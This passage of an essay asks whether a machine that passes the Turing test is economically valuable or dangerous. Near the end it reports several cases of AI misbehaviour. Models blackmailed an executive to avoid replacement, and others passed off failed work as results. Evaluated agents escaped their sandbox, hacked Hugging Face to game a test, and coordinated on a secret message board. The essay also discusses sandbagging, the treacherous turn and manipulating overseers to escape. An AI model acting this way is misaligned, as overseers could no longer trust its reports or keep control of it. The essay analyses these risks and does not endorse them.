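Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation for GDPval and found that an expert could save time and money by trying the model first and doing the task herself if the result was unsatisfactory. Their graders needed more than an hour for each comparison, but the tasks took seven hours to do. If checking a seven-hour task takes one hour and the model costs almost nothing, trying the model first saves money on average if it succeeds more than one time in seven. Machines may therefore be worth using on long tasks well before they are reliable, but may not be worth using on short tasks that are hard to check.

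Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took only 11 minutes on average, but they had the professional's finished work to compare against, which a client who needed the machine wouldn't have.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what the index scores are worth. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8%, a client with a typical $200 project should spend no more than about $32 on the attempt and the check together, far less than the $150 limit. At Fable 5.2's 41.3%, the sum rises to $83, or to $261 for a project at the average price of $633. Many attempts cost less than the limit, and a sensible client would give the machine only the kinds of project it does well, so the real figures should be more favourable.

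Prices are also falling. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a lower price than the previous version had. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work at about a twentieth of the cost per task.

GPT-4.5 shows how little a pass can matter to customers. In the San Diego study, judges identified it as human more often than they did the real people. In April 2025, two weeks after the preprint appeared, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the interface through which developers pay to use its models. The company said that a newer model, GPT-4.1, did as well or better on many tasks at a much lower cost and with less delay.

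### Law and liability

The law can keep a capable machine out of a job, or make it more expensive than the people it would replace. Where a licensed doctor or engineer has to sign for a decision, a machine can prepare the papers, but somebody still has to pay the professional to sign. The European Union's AI Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, so the machine cannot stand in for a person unnoticed. Judging by the job interviews, this disclosure may do employers very little harm.

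Mistakes are a more serious problem. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The exchange was an ordinary customer-support chat, which is about the easiest kind of work for a language model.

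In the $40 example, the client saved $8 when checking cost $10. If one attempt in 500 contained an undetected mistake that cost $5,000, the expected loss would be $10 per attempt, which is more than the saving. People make costly mistakes too, so only the machine's additional mistakes should count against it. But a firm usually knows its employees' error rates better than those of a model it has just adopted.

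### What firms have gained so far

Adoption figures measure use rather than capability, since a firm may ignore a machine that could do the work or buy one that can't. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the share that do has been rising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that close to 53% of the population used generative AI within three years of its mass-market release, a faster uptake than that of the personal computer or the internet.

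Profits have been slower to respond. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports a finding by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. He found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat across 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms.

The machines may still be useful even if profit margins don't change, because competition can force companies to pass the gains on to customers. Stanford HAI estimates the benefit to American consumers, beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year by early 2026.

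A large gain on one task can also become a modest gain in the finished product. Suppose a hypothetical software release takes 100 hours, 36 of them coding. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 13 hours and the release 77, so a team can make 30% more releases in the same time. To gain more, the firm has to change how it does the other 64 hours of work, which include deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it.

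Brynjolfsson argues that this is normal, because firms usually have to reorganise before a new technology pays. In his example, a bookseller replaces its cashiers with robots and saves a little money, whereas Amazon changed how people find and buy books. Patwardhan and colleagues make the same point about electricity and computers, which took years or decades to spread through the economy. If they are right, the flat margins of 2026 are a poor guide to margins in 2036. The flat margins are still evidence against the expectation that a pass would bring rapid economic change by itself.

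Employment figures are also hard to interpret because other things change at the same time. The Netherlands has 62,000 fewer self-employed workers than a year ago, but Welingelichte Kringen attributes most of the fall to stricter checks on sham self-employment. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with a market in which people use the machines and still do much of the work.

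### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson thinks that imitating people is the wrong goal even if it succeeds. He distinguishes *automation*, in which a machine does what a worker already does, from *augmentation*, in which it lets the worker do something new. Either can make the economy more productive, but automation reduces the worker's bargaining power because her employer can use the machine instead of her. If the machine is useful only with her skills, she can insist on a share of the income it produces.

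The trap is that if automation goes far enough, the people who control the machines could hold most of the wealth, and political power tends to follow wealth. Everyone else might live well on redistributed income, but they would depend on people who no longer needed them, and would have no way to improve their position.

Brynjolfsson believes that researchers, businesses and policy-makers all have too much incentive to automate. A researcher who copies a human skill knows in advance that the skill is possible and useful. Labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget, and a manager can automate one task at a time and measure the saving without redesigning the business. The manager's accounts don't include the harm to the worker's family and town.

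He also argues that imitating people creates less value. Suppose that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated all the work of his time 3,500 years ago, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had all these goods and services without working, but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the value created since then comes from goods and services that didn't exist at the time, and 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Machines contribute most to creating new goods and services when they do things people can't, such as searching billions of web pages.

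The San Diego persona prompt had the model hide what it knows, but a client would want it to use all of its knowledge.

The best objection is that the same machine often automates one person's work and augments another's. A bulldozer augments its driver and replaces a crew with shovels. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, argue that a machine which automates a scarce skill can augment everyone who lacks it. Satellite navigation copied what experienced taxi drivers knew about a city, which let many other people drive for a living. Brynjolfsson's own study of customer support fits this argument, because the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and mostly helped beginners. Imitating people can therefore raise some workers' value while lowering others', and asking researchers to avoid it would mean giving up both effects.

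This objection weakens Brynjolfsson's advice about what to build more than his fear about bargaining power. Taxi passengers still needed a driver, and beginners still had to answer the chats, whereas he fears a machine that leaves workers no such role.

Mazeika and colleagues explain why AI might be different in that respect. When electronic calculators replaced the people who did sums for a living, those people could learn other work that the calculators couldn't do. A machine with general cognitive skills could learn the new jobs too. Brynjolfsson's remedy of inventing new kinds of work would then protect workers only until the machine had learned to do that work. Even Fable 5.2 still fails at 59% of the freelance projects, most of them in long-established trades.

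## Whether a machine that passes is dangerous

A machine that fails at most freelance work can still do harm by talking to people. Passing the Turing test bears most directly on the risk that a machine will deceive people about what they are talking to, because it has to do that to pass. In *Large language models pass the Turing test*, Jones and Bergen call the test an exacting measure of a model's ability to make people falsely believe that it is a person. They think models that pass could help to spread misinformation and carry out social engineering, or tricking people into handing over money, passwords or access. The claim that a machine poses an existential risk is much larger, and a judge in the test can observe few of the steps that would lead to such a catastrophe.

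### Impersonation and fraud

Criminals already impersonate people on a large scale. In 2025 the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, received over a million reports of imposter scams, with reported losses of over $3.5 billion. People have reported them more often than any other kind of fraud since 2020, though investment scams cost victims more that year, at over $7.9 billion. Reported losses to all fraud were about $16 billion, which the FTC calls the highest on record and about 25% more than in 2024.

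Most of these scams don't need AI, so the totals show how much money is at stake rather than how much was stolen with AI's help. The FBI first counted AI-related crime separately in its report on 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI could confirm the use of AI in $632 million of investment fraud, about 7% of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams.

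The FBI thinks its figures for AI fraud may be too low. They can't include victims who never realised a machine was involved, and there will be more of these victims as machines get better at passing. But the FBI's examples of AI fraud also include cloned voices and forged identity documents, which a text-based Turing test doesn't measure.

A convincing machine probably matters most because it is cheap. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that a shortage of human workers has held back scams and influence campaigns. Suppose a fraudster pays someone $2 to hold each conversation, and one target in 2,000 loses $3,500, roughly the average loss per report in the FTC's imposter figures. Each conversation brings in $1.75 on average, so the fraudster loses 25 cents. If a model holds the conversation for 10 cents and fools people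 equally often, the fraudster makes $1.65.

At 10 cents a conversation, the fraud breaks even with one victim in 35,000, so even a much less convincing machine could be profitable. The fraudster's targets also have a harder time spotting a machine than Turing's judge, who knows that one witness is a machine and has a real person to compare it with. Even ELIZA won almost a quarter of its games against judges who were trying to identify the machine. Passing the test is therefore good evidence that criminals could use a model to impersonate people in short chats, but they could also use a model that fails.

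Some frauds take weeks of conversation. Jones and Bergen suggest that longer tests would give a better estimate of how well a model could keep up such a deception. They also suggest teaching people the tactics that exposed the models in San Diego.

### Dennett's counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the damage would go far beyond fraud. In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, excerpted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called machines that pass as human online "counterfeit people" and described them as "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He believed they could destroy economies and human freedom.

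In a passage quoted in the blog post *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), he argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever controls people's attention can undermine that consent. He says counterfeit people would let the most powerful individuals, companies and governments distract and confuse the public and exploit its fears until citizens went along with their own subjugation.

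The machines in this argument don't need their own goals, because the people who run them supply the goals. They also don't need to be smarter than humans, as long as there are enough of them. Of all the arguments that a machine that passes is dangerous, this one relies most on what the test measures.

Jones and Bergen also worry that machines could stand in for friends, colleagues and romantic partners, as well as strangers online. People might spend more and more time with them, much as social media replaced some of the contact it imitates. Whoever controlled the machines would gain influence over their users' opinions and behaviour. They also discuss Dennett's comparison with forged money, which makes real money worth less. If any friendly stranger might be a machine, people may come to value friendly strangers less.

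It's less clear that most of the danger comes from machines posing as people. Advertisements and news feeds capture attention without doing so, and many users form attachments to chatbots they know to be machines. If an openly artificial companion can influence its user as much as one that passes for human, banning the impersonation would remove only part of the danger.

Dennett wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along, as the law does with forged money. He proposed a technical mark like the pattern on banknotes that photocopiers are built to detect and block. Text is harder to protect than a banknote because anyone can reword it, which can remove a mark hidden in the choice of words.

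### Rules that make machines identify themselves

The European Union has adopted something close to Dennett's remedy. Article 50 of its AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Companies that provide a chatbot or similar system must design it so that people learn from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, which would prevent a compliant chatbot from passing a Turing test.

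The legal text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, exempts cases where the machine's nature is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The San Diego judges knew that a machine was present and still chose wrongly, which suggests that this will seldom be obvious from a short text chat. The Commission wants the exemption read narrowly. Another exemption covers some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime.

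The duty also doesn't apply when a human stands between the machine and the customer, so it doesn't seem to cover the support agents in Brynjolfsson's study, who decided whether to send the replies an AI suggested.

Providers must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this marking rule, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Both duties now apply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code for marking and labelling AI content by early August.

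*Label Me This* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, points out that the people most responsible for impersonation and fraud are the least likely to label anything. The rule "binds those intending to comply". Machine-readable marks help somewhat, because the developer adds them whatever the user intends. But a fraudster can run an open model such as LLaMa privately without adding them. Article 50 will probably do more to stop companies from passing off sales bots as people than to stop organised crime.

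### Persuading people and seeming human

Telling people that they are dealing with a machine also does little to limit its power to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive. Their own experiments, the largest test so far of AI against skilled human persuaders, suggest that persuasion depends on something other than seeming human.

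The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

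The table shows how many points further each group of humans moved people than the control conversations did, and how many more points the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
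| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching made their messages longer and more factual, but the improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers found no one among 275 people who was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

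In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it could provide. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally associated with changes of mind.

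Hackenburg and colleagues then slowed the AI to human speed and told it to write messages of human length. Participants rated this version 7.5 points more humanlike than the unrestricted AI, but the changes also made its arguments seem weaker and reduced its effect on their opinions by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters.

The San Diego experiment imposed similar limits on speed and length, at about 50 words per message. A machine in the imitation game therefore loses much of what makes it unusually persuasive, and it can pass by playing a shy teenager who never changes anybody's mind. A machine that is openly a machine can still change people's minds by presenting many facts. Passing is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for exceptional persuasive power, though a machine can have both abilities. The slowed AI, for example, seemed more human and still argued as well as a coached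 champion.

The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, when the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Repeated conversations might make the effects last, but nobody has tested that with these systems. All the participants had signed up for paid surveys, but strangers who have not agreed to a 14-minute political conversation may leave.

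### Playing a liar and being one

Deception and manipulation could do enormous harm without ending humanity's control over its future. The EU's AI Act treats deception and loss of control separately. Article 50 covers disclosure, while other parts of the Act require makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks such as loss of control, the European Commission notes.

To pose an existential risk, as the forum commenter aogara noted, a machine would have to pursue goals that conflict with ours and be able to overpower us. A machine that passes the Turing test pursues a goal in the weak sense that it chooses replies to convince the judge and adjusts them when the judge changes approach. But that goal comes from the prompt and lasts only as long as the test. A machine that threatens humanity would need goals that guide its actions over weeks or years and across many tasks.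 A two-hour conversation could show that a machine can stick to an aim for that long, which is some evidence, but it can't show what the machine would do with an open-ended project or if nobody gave it a goal.

The test shows even less about whether those goals conflict with ours. In San Diego, the models lied because the researchers had told them to, in a game that the participants had agreed to play. An AI that deceived people for its own ends might produce the same transcript, so the judge couldn't tell which kind of AI had written it.

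Researchers looking for deception of that kind have to create situations in which nobody asks the model to deceive. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put models from several companies into simulated businesses, where they read emails suggesting that they were about to be replaced. Some tried to prevent this by threatening to expose an executive's affair. The scenario was artificial and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so it shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

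Less dramatic examples occurred in 2026 during ordinary work. GPT-5.5 supplied a substitute picture of a bathroom, and another model presented failed runs to Epoch as a finding. Nobody told either model to mislead anyone. But neither case requires a lasting goal to explain it, since a model could do the same by mistake or because it had learned to produce work that looks finished.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed why the instruction matters. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as that AIs should enslave humans. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. By analogy, training a model to impersonate people might be fairly harmless if the training makes clear that everyone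 has agreed to a game, and riskier if it doesn't. Nobody seems to have tested this with a model trained to pass the Turing test.

The judge in a Turing test learns only how well the machine talks, which doesn't show whether it could overpower us. A machine could talk very well without being able to break into computer systems, run a laboratory or control money, and the judge can't check any claim it makes about these abilities.

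### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the argument into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) and gave each step a probability. His argument concerns systems with advanced abilities, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) explains as outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring power in today's world, such as science, engineering, political or military strategy, and persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

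Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and the first five premises concern events before 2070.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure in 2021 | Is a pass evidence for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Some, if the test is long and the judges are experts |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | Hardly any |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | A little, about how attractive a faulty system might look |
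| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | No |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | A little, because manipulation is one route to power |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

The probability that all six are true is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five figures would more than double the result, to 12%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

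Passing the Turing test adds little support to the incentives premise. Companies want capable machines for the money they earn, and armies want them for the advantage they give. Neither incentive depends on a machine winning an imitation game. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from sale to developers even though it had passed.

The third premise, that a system with bad goals could still look good enough to use, is related to the test. A machine that passes has persuaded a judge that it is human, and the people who decide whether to release a model also have to judge it. But unlike Turing's judge, they can put the same question to a thousand copies of the model, read its working notes and study its internal calculations.

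Suppose a machine passes a two-hour test with expert judges, and this convinces someone that Carlsmith's first premise is certain to come true. On his 2021 figures, the probability of catastrophe rises from 5% to about 8%. If the incentives premise also becomes certain, it rises to just under 10%. Any further increase has to come from the later premises, which concern the system's goals and whether people can stop it.

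Multiplying the probabilities of the argument's premises can give too low a total, because people may forget that each estimate should assume all the earlier premises are true. For example, if AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that would suggest that they were strong and that people had trouble controlling them. Anyone estimating the fifth premise should take this into account.

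### Why a long pass might still be a warning

A two-hour test would require several abilities that a dangerous machine would also need. The machine would have to plan ahead, since a detail it invents in the first ten minutes could expose it an hour later. It would need an accurate idea of what the judge believed and suspected. It would also have to hide what it knew and could do, including knowledge an expert was trying to draw out.

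The philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014) how a machine could use the same abilities against its makers. A machine whose goals conflict with theirs, but is still too weak to resist them, has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough. Bostrom called the moment when it stops pretending the "treacherous turn". Until then, it would have to understand what its overseers expect and behave accordingly.

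Bostrom also lists social manipulation among six powers that could help an AI take control. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technological research and making money. An AI confined to one computer might use social manipulation to persuade its keepers to let it out, or to recruit people to act for it in the physical world. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that AI systems with misaligned objectives could influence the judgment of the people who audit them.

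A long pass is a better reason for concern than a short one, because five minutes of small talk requires little planning. If a model suddenly became able to keep up a false identity for two hours, its developers should worry more about whether their own checks could catch it lying. Someone using Carlsmith's figures might then raise the fifth premise from 40% to 60%. With the first two premises already set at 100%, the total would be about 15%.

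But the test would measure only the ability to deceive, and in a fairly narrow setting. The AI that moved opinions by 13 points on a 100-point scale only had to get people to change their answers on a survey, and in the donation experiment at most £1 was at stake. Persuading a guard to break the law, or an engineer to hand over control of a data centre, is much harder, and success at the easier tasks doesn't show how often such attempts would work.

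*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* adds another condition, "situational awareness", meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. An AI needs this to behave well under observation and badly later. The models in the San Diego study were told in their prompt that they were about to take part in a Turing test, so the result doesn't show whether they could have worked out their situation themselves. A long test without that explanation could show this, but the machine would then have no reason to pose as human unless someone had trained it to.

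Passing the long test would be more a cause for worry than failing it would be a reassurance, because a machine could easily fail on purpose but couldn't pass by luck for long. If it had goals to hide and understood that passing would alarm people, it would have a reason to fail.

### From a pass to superintelligence

Carlsmith writes that he focuses less than some others on very rapid growth in AI abilities, or on machines that improve themselves. Other writers see rapid self-improvement as the main reason a machine as capable as a person would be so dangerous. They expect it to design a better machine, which would design a better one still, until one was a *superintelligence*, far more capable than any human at nearly everything. If they are right, the first time a machine passes the test matters because AI would stay at human level only briefly. Bostrom compared progress in AI to a train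 that may go straight through "Humanville Station" without slowing down.

The argument that a passing machine is dangerous has three steps: a machine that passes has human-level ability, a machine with human-level ability can improve itself, and self-improvement leads to superintelligence. Passing a long test gives some support to the first step, for the reasons that apply to intelligence in general, but passing a short test with a persona prompt gives very little. Self-improvement requires skill at AI research, which means running experiments for weeks, writing reliable software and choosing which ideas to pursue. A judge could ask the machine about this work but couldn't watch it do any. A machine with an ordinary person's abilities also wouldn't improve itself much, because most people can't design a better AI.

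Whether self-improvement would lead to superintelligence depends on how hard each further improvement is. Bostrom expresses this as

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort spent improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how strongly the system resists improvement. Once the AI does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its ability. If recalcitrance stays the same, ability then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles whenever ability doubles, ability grows by the same amount each year. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows down. Talking to a machine can't reveal which of these is true, because recalcitrance depends on how many good ideas remain and how much computing power it takes to test them.

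The test also can't measure how far a machine has gone beyond human level. A machine that is slightly better than people and one that is a thousand times better can both pass by imitating the same ordinary person. Someone who repeated the test every year would see a series of passes but miss the most important change, which is how far the machines' abilities had grown past ours.

AI passed quickly through human level in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found AI no more persuasive than people on average, and within three years AI was beating champion debaters. This supports Bostrom's train analogy, but only for one skill. People built the better models, and much of AI's advantage came from writing quickly, which machines could do long before they could argue well.

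Turing also expected machines to overtake us. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk he gave in Manchester in about 1951, he said that once machines had begun to think, it would not take them long to "outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could talk to one another to sharpen their wits. He concluded that at some stage we should expect them "to take control", and cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people destroy their machines for fear of being overtaken.

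Turing did not base this on the imitation game, which he had published the year before. He also did not explain why machines that surpassed us would want control, and most of Carlsmith's argument depends on that question of goals. In a BBC talk in May 1951 he was more cautious. He suggested that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, and thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

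Turing's two reasons apply better to language models than to the machines of 1951. A company can keep a model indefinitely, run thousands of copies at once and let them exchange messages. A judge in the imitation game talks to one copy for a few minutes and doesn't see what the copies could do together.

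## Useful or dangerous machines that could fail the test

Sempere's *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test* (January 2023) gives a reason to doubt that a machine must pass the Turing test before it can cause economic change or danger. Sempere wrote it after working on a forecast that used Samotsvety's demanding definition. The title refers to a test in the film *Blade Runner* for telling androids from humans. The androids can pass for people except when they talk about very specific emotions and memories.

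### Quirks that customers don't mind

Sempere expected real machines to keep such giveaways. A language model might sound bland, overuse certain phrases, or know little about things people rarely discuss, such as intimate fears, shame and the details of sexual attraction. It might also be unaware of recent news or fail to understand some jokes or read pictures made of typed characters. An image generator might draw hands and teeth badly or make everything a little too pretty.

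Sempere's example is a portrait of himself, which he made by combining his own picture with a historical image and using OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 to add a white shirt under the jacket. An expert might have been able to tell that a machine had worked on it, but he liked it and put it on his social media profiles. He thought that trouble drawing teeth likewise showed little about whether image generators could replace many thousands of artists.

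He concluded that "nitpicks and gotchas" for telling machines from humans are not very relevant to predicting how the machines will affect the world. A system that met the forecast's definition might take a very long time to arrive, even if AI had already had a large economic impact. He would rather forecast something closer to that impact.

The argument works well for catchphrases and badly drawn teeth, which may not make a machine any less valuable. But Sempere's list also includes difficulty in producing original ideas, which limits a machine's value and would matter a great deal to a publisher or a research laboratory. A win rate alone doesn't show which kind of flaw the judges noticed.

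Some of the quirks were also easy to hide. The San Diego researchers supplied recent news in the prompt, the persona's slang replaced the bland style, and questions about human experience helped judges very little. The "always" in Sempere's title therefore looks too strong, at least for short conversations, but his argument only requires the quirks to last until machines have become valuable or dangerous.

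### How a capable machine loses

Turing allowed that a thinking machine might lose the game, and some ways of losing, such as knowing too much, become more likely as machines improve. Judges in San Diego were among the most accurate when they took ignorance as a sign of humanity. *Large language models pass the Turing test* quotes one judge who chose correctly because "They didn't know something that any AI should know."

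Suppose a judge asks three questions, each of which one person in five can answer. If knowing one answer doesn't make a person more likely to know the others, a person will get all three right less than 1% of the time, so a witness who gets them all right is almost certainly the machine. A weak model that can answer half of such questions will get all three right one time in eight. A model that can answer all of them will give itself away every time unless it withholds an answer.

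Replying too fast can also reveal a machine, so Jones and Bergen delayed their machine's replies. A customer who wants a contract summarised wouldn't benefit from the delay.

A machine may also fail the test solely because it admits to being a machine. Judges asked whether the witness was human in 19% of the San Diego games. A machine that imitated people perfectly but answered this question truthfully would lose those games and win half of the rest, for a win rate of about 40%. Over a few hundred games, that would be a clear failure.

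Finally, developers usually train a model to be a helpful assistant rather than to imitate a stranger in a chat window. GPT-4o was a successful product and the default model in ChatGPT when Jones and Bergen published their preprint. It won only 27 of its 125 games, even though the plain prompt told it to convince the judge that it was human.

### What customers pay for

The clearest test of Sempere's economic claim is whether people pay for machines that aren't designed to seem human. Of the two leading AI companies, Anthropic has the more reliable sales figures. They come from a prospectus it filed with US regulators before a planned share sale, so it faces legal penalties for misleading investors. OpenAI has not published such a filing, and most of its figures come from unnamed people or from documents meant for investors. They are also annualised, which usually means one month's sales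 multiplied by twelve.

The quarterly figures in the table come from *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The OpenAI figures come from *OpenAI's annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (Financial Express, 2026) and *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

| Company | Period | Revenue | Origin of the figure |
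|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion in the quarter | Company filing |
| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion in the quarter | Company filing |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $17 billion in the quarter | Company filing |
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | Over $20 billion a year | Its chief financial officer |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion a year | Unnamed people, speaking to Bloomberg |
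| OpenAI | End of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion a year | Investor documents cited by the *Financial Times* |

Earlier reports had put OpenAI's September figure at about $70 billion. An unnamed person told CNBC that the higher number counted gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as Nvidia, to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's exact size is therefore uncertain, but even the lower figure is more than double the previous December's.

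Coding products account for part of this growth, but it is unclear how much. Bloomberg's unnamed sources credited strong demand for OpenAI's coding software, without giving an amount. Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that programmers delegate work to. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, an investor's profile of Anthropic, puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026. The filings imply that Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $4.7 billion, or $19 billion a year, so Claude Code brought in roughly 13% of it. Coding as a whole probably brought in more, since programmers can also use Claude through other companies' tools.

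Anthropic says its own product, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The company's own count doesn't measure how much work people put into directing and checking the code.

Seeming human does almost nothing to help sell a program that writes code, because the buyer knows the code came from a machine and cares whether it works. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of the revenue comes without a long-term commitment, so many customers can stop paying soon after the machine stops being useful.

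A machine is more useful if customers can give it instructions in ordinary language. The Turing test requires this ability too, but a machine that has it would still fail if it began every reply by saying that it is a machine. Companionship is probably the main use for which seeming human adds value. OpenAI says its products have more than a billion weekly users, and some of them may be paying for a partner who seems like a person.

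The revenue shows that a machine can be valuable without posing as a human, but not that AI has transformed the economy. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year. Together with OpenAI's $50 billion, that is about 0.1% of the world economy. Customers may gain much more than they pay. However, Anthropic's expenses were slightly higher than its revenue that quarter, and its quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%.

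### Attacks on computer networks

Hacking is another ability that could make a machine dangerous even if it failed the Turing test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from the first survey to complete control. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

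AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

The simulations were easier than a real attack on a well-run company because they had no active defenders and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but can't be sure about well-defended ones.

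The simulation had no defenders for the model to fool, so a humanlike manner couldn't have helped it. Such a manner might help at an earlier stage of a real attack. AISI's conclusion applies once an attacker has access to a network, and criminals often get access by tricking an employee. A machine that can pass for a colleague would be useful for that, although attackers also get in through stolen passwords and unpatched software.

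The second case happened outside a simulation, in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) published a statement about the incident on 21 July and brought in outside investigators. Fortune (2026) reported that month that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI said the agents had no malicious intent and acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

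The research organisation METR later judged that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Either way, they used unauthorised methods to pursue a goal that people had given them.

The agents also worked together. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), they used a secret message board to carry out the attack, which the independent groups METR and Redwood Research analysed in a 91-page report. A judge who questioned one agent for five minutes would not have learned what a group of them might do.

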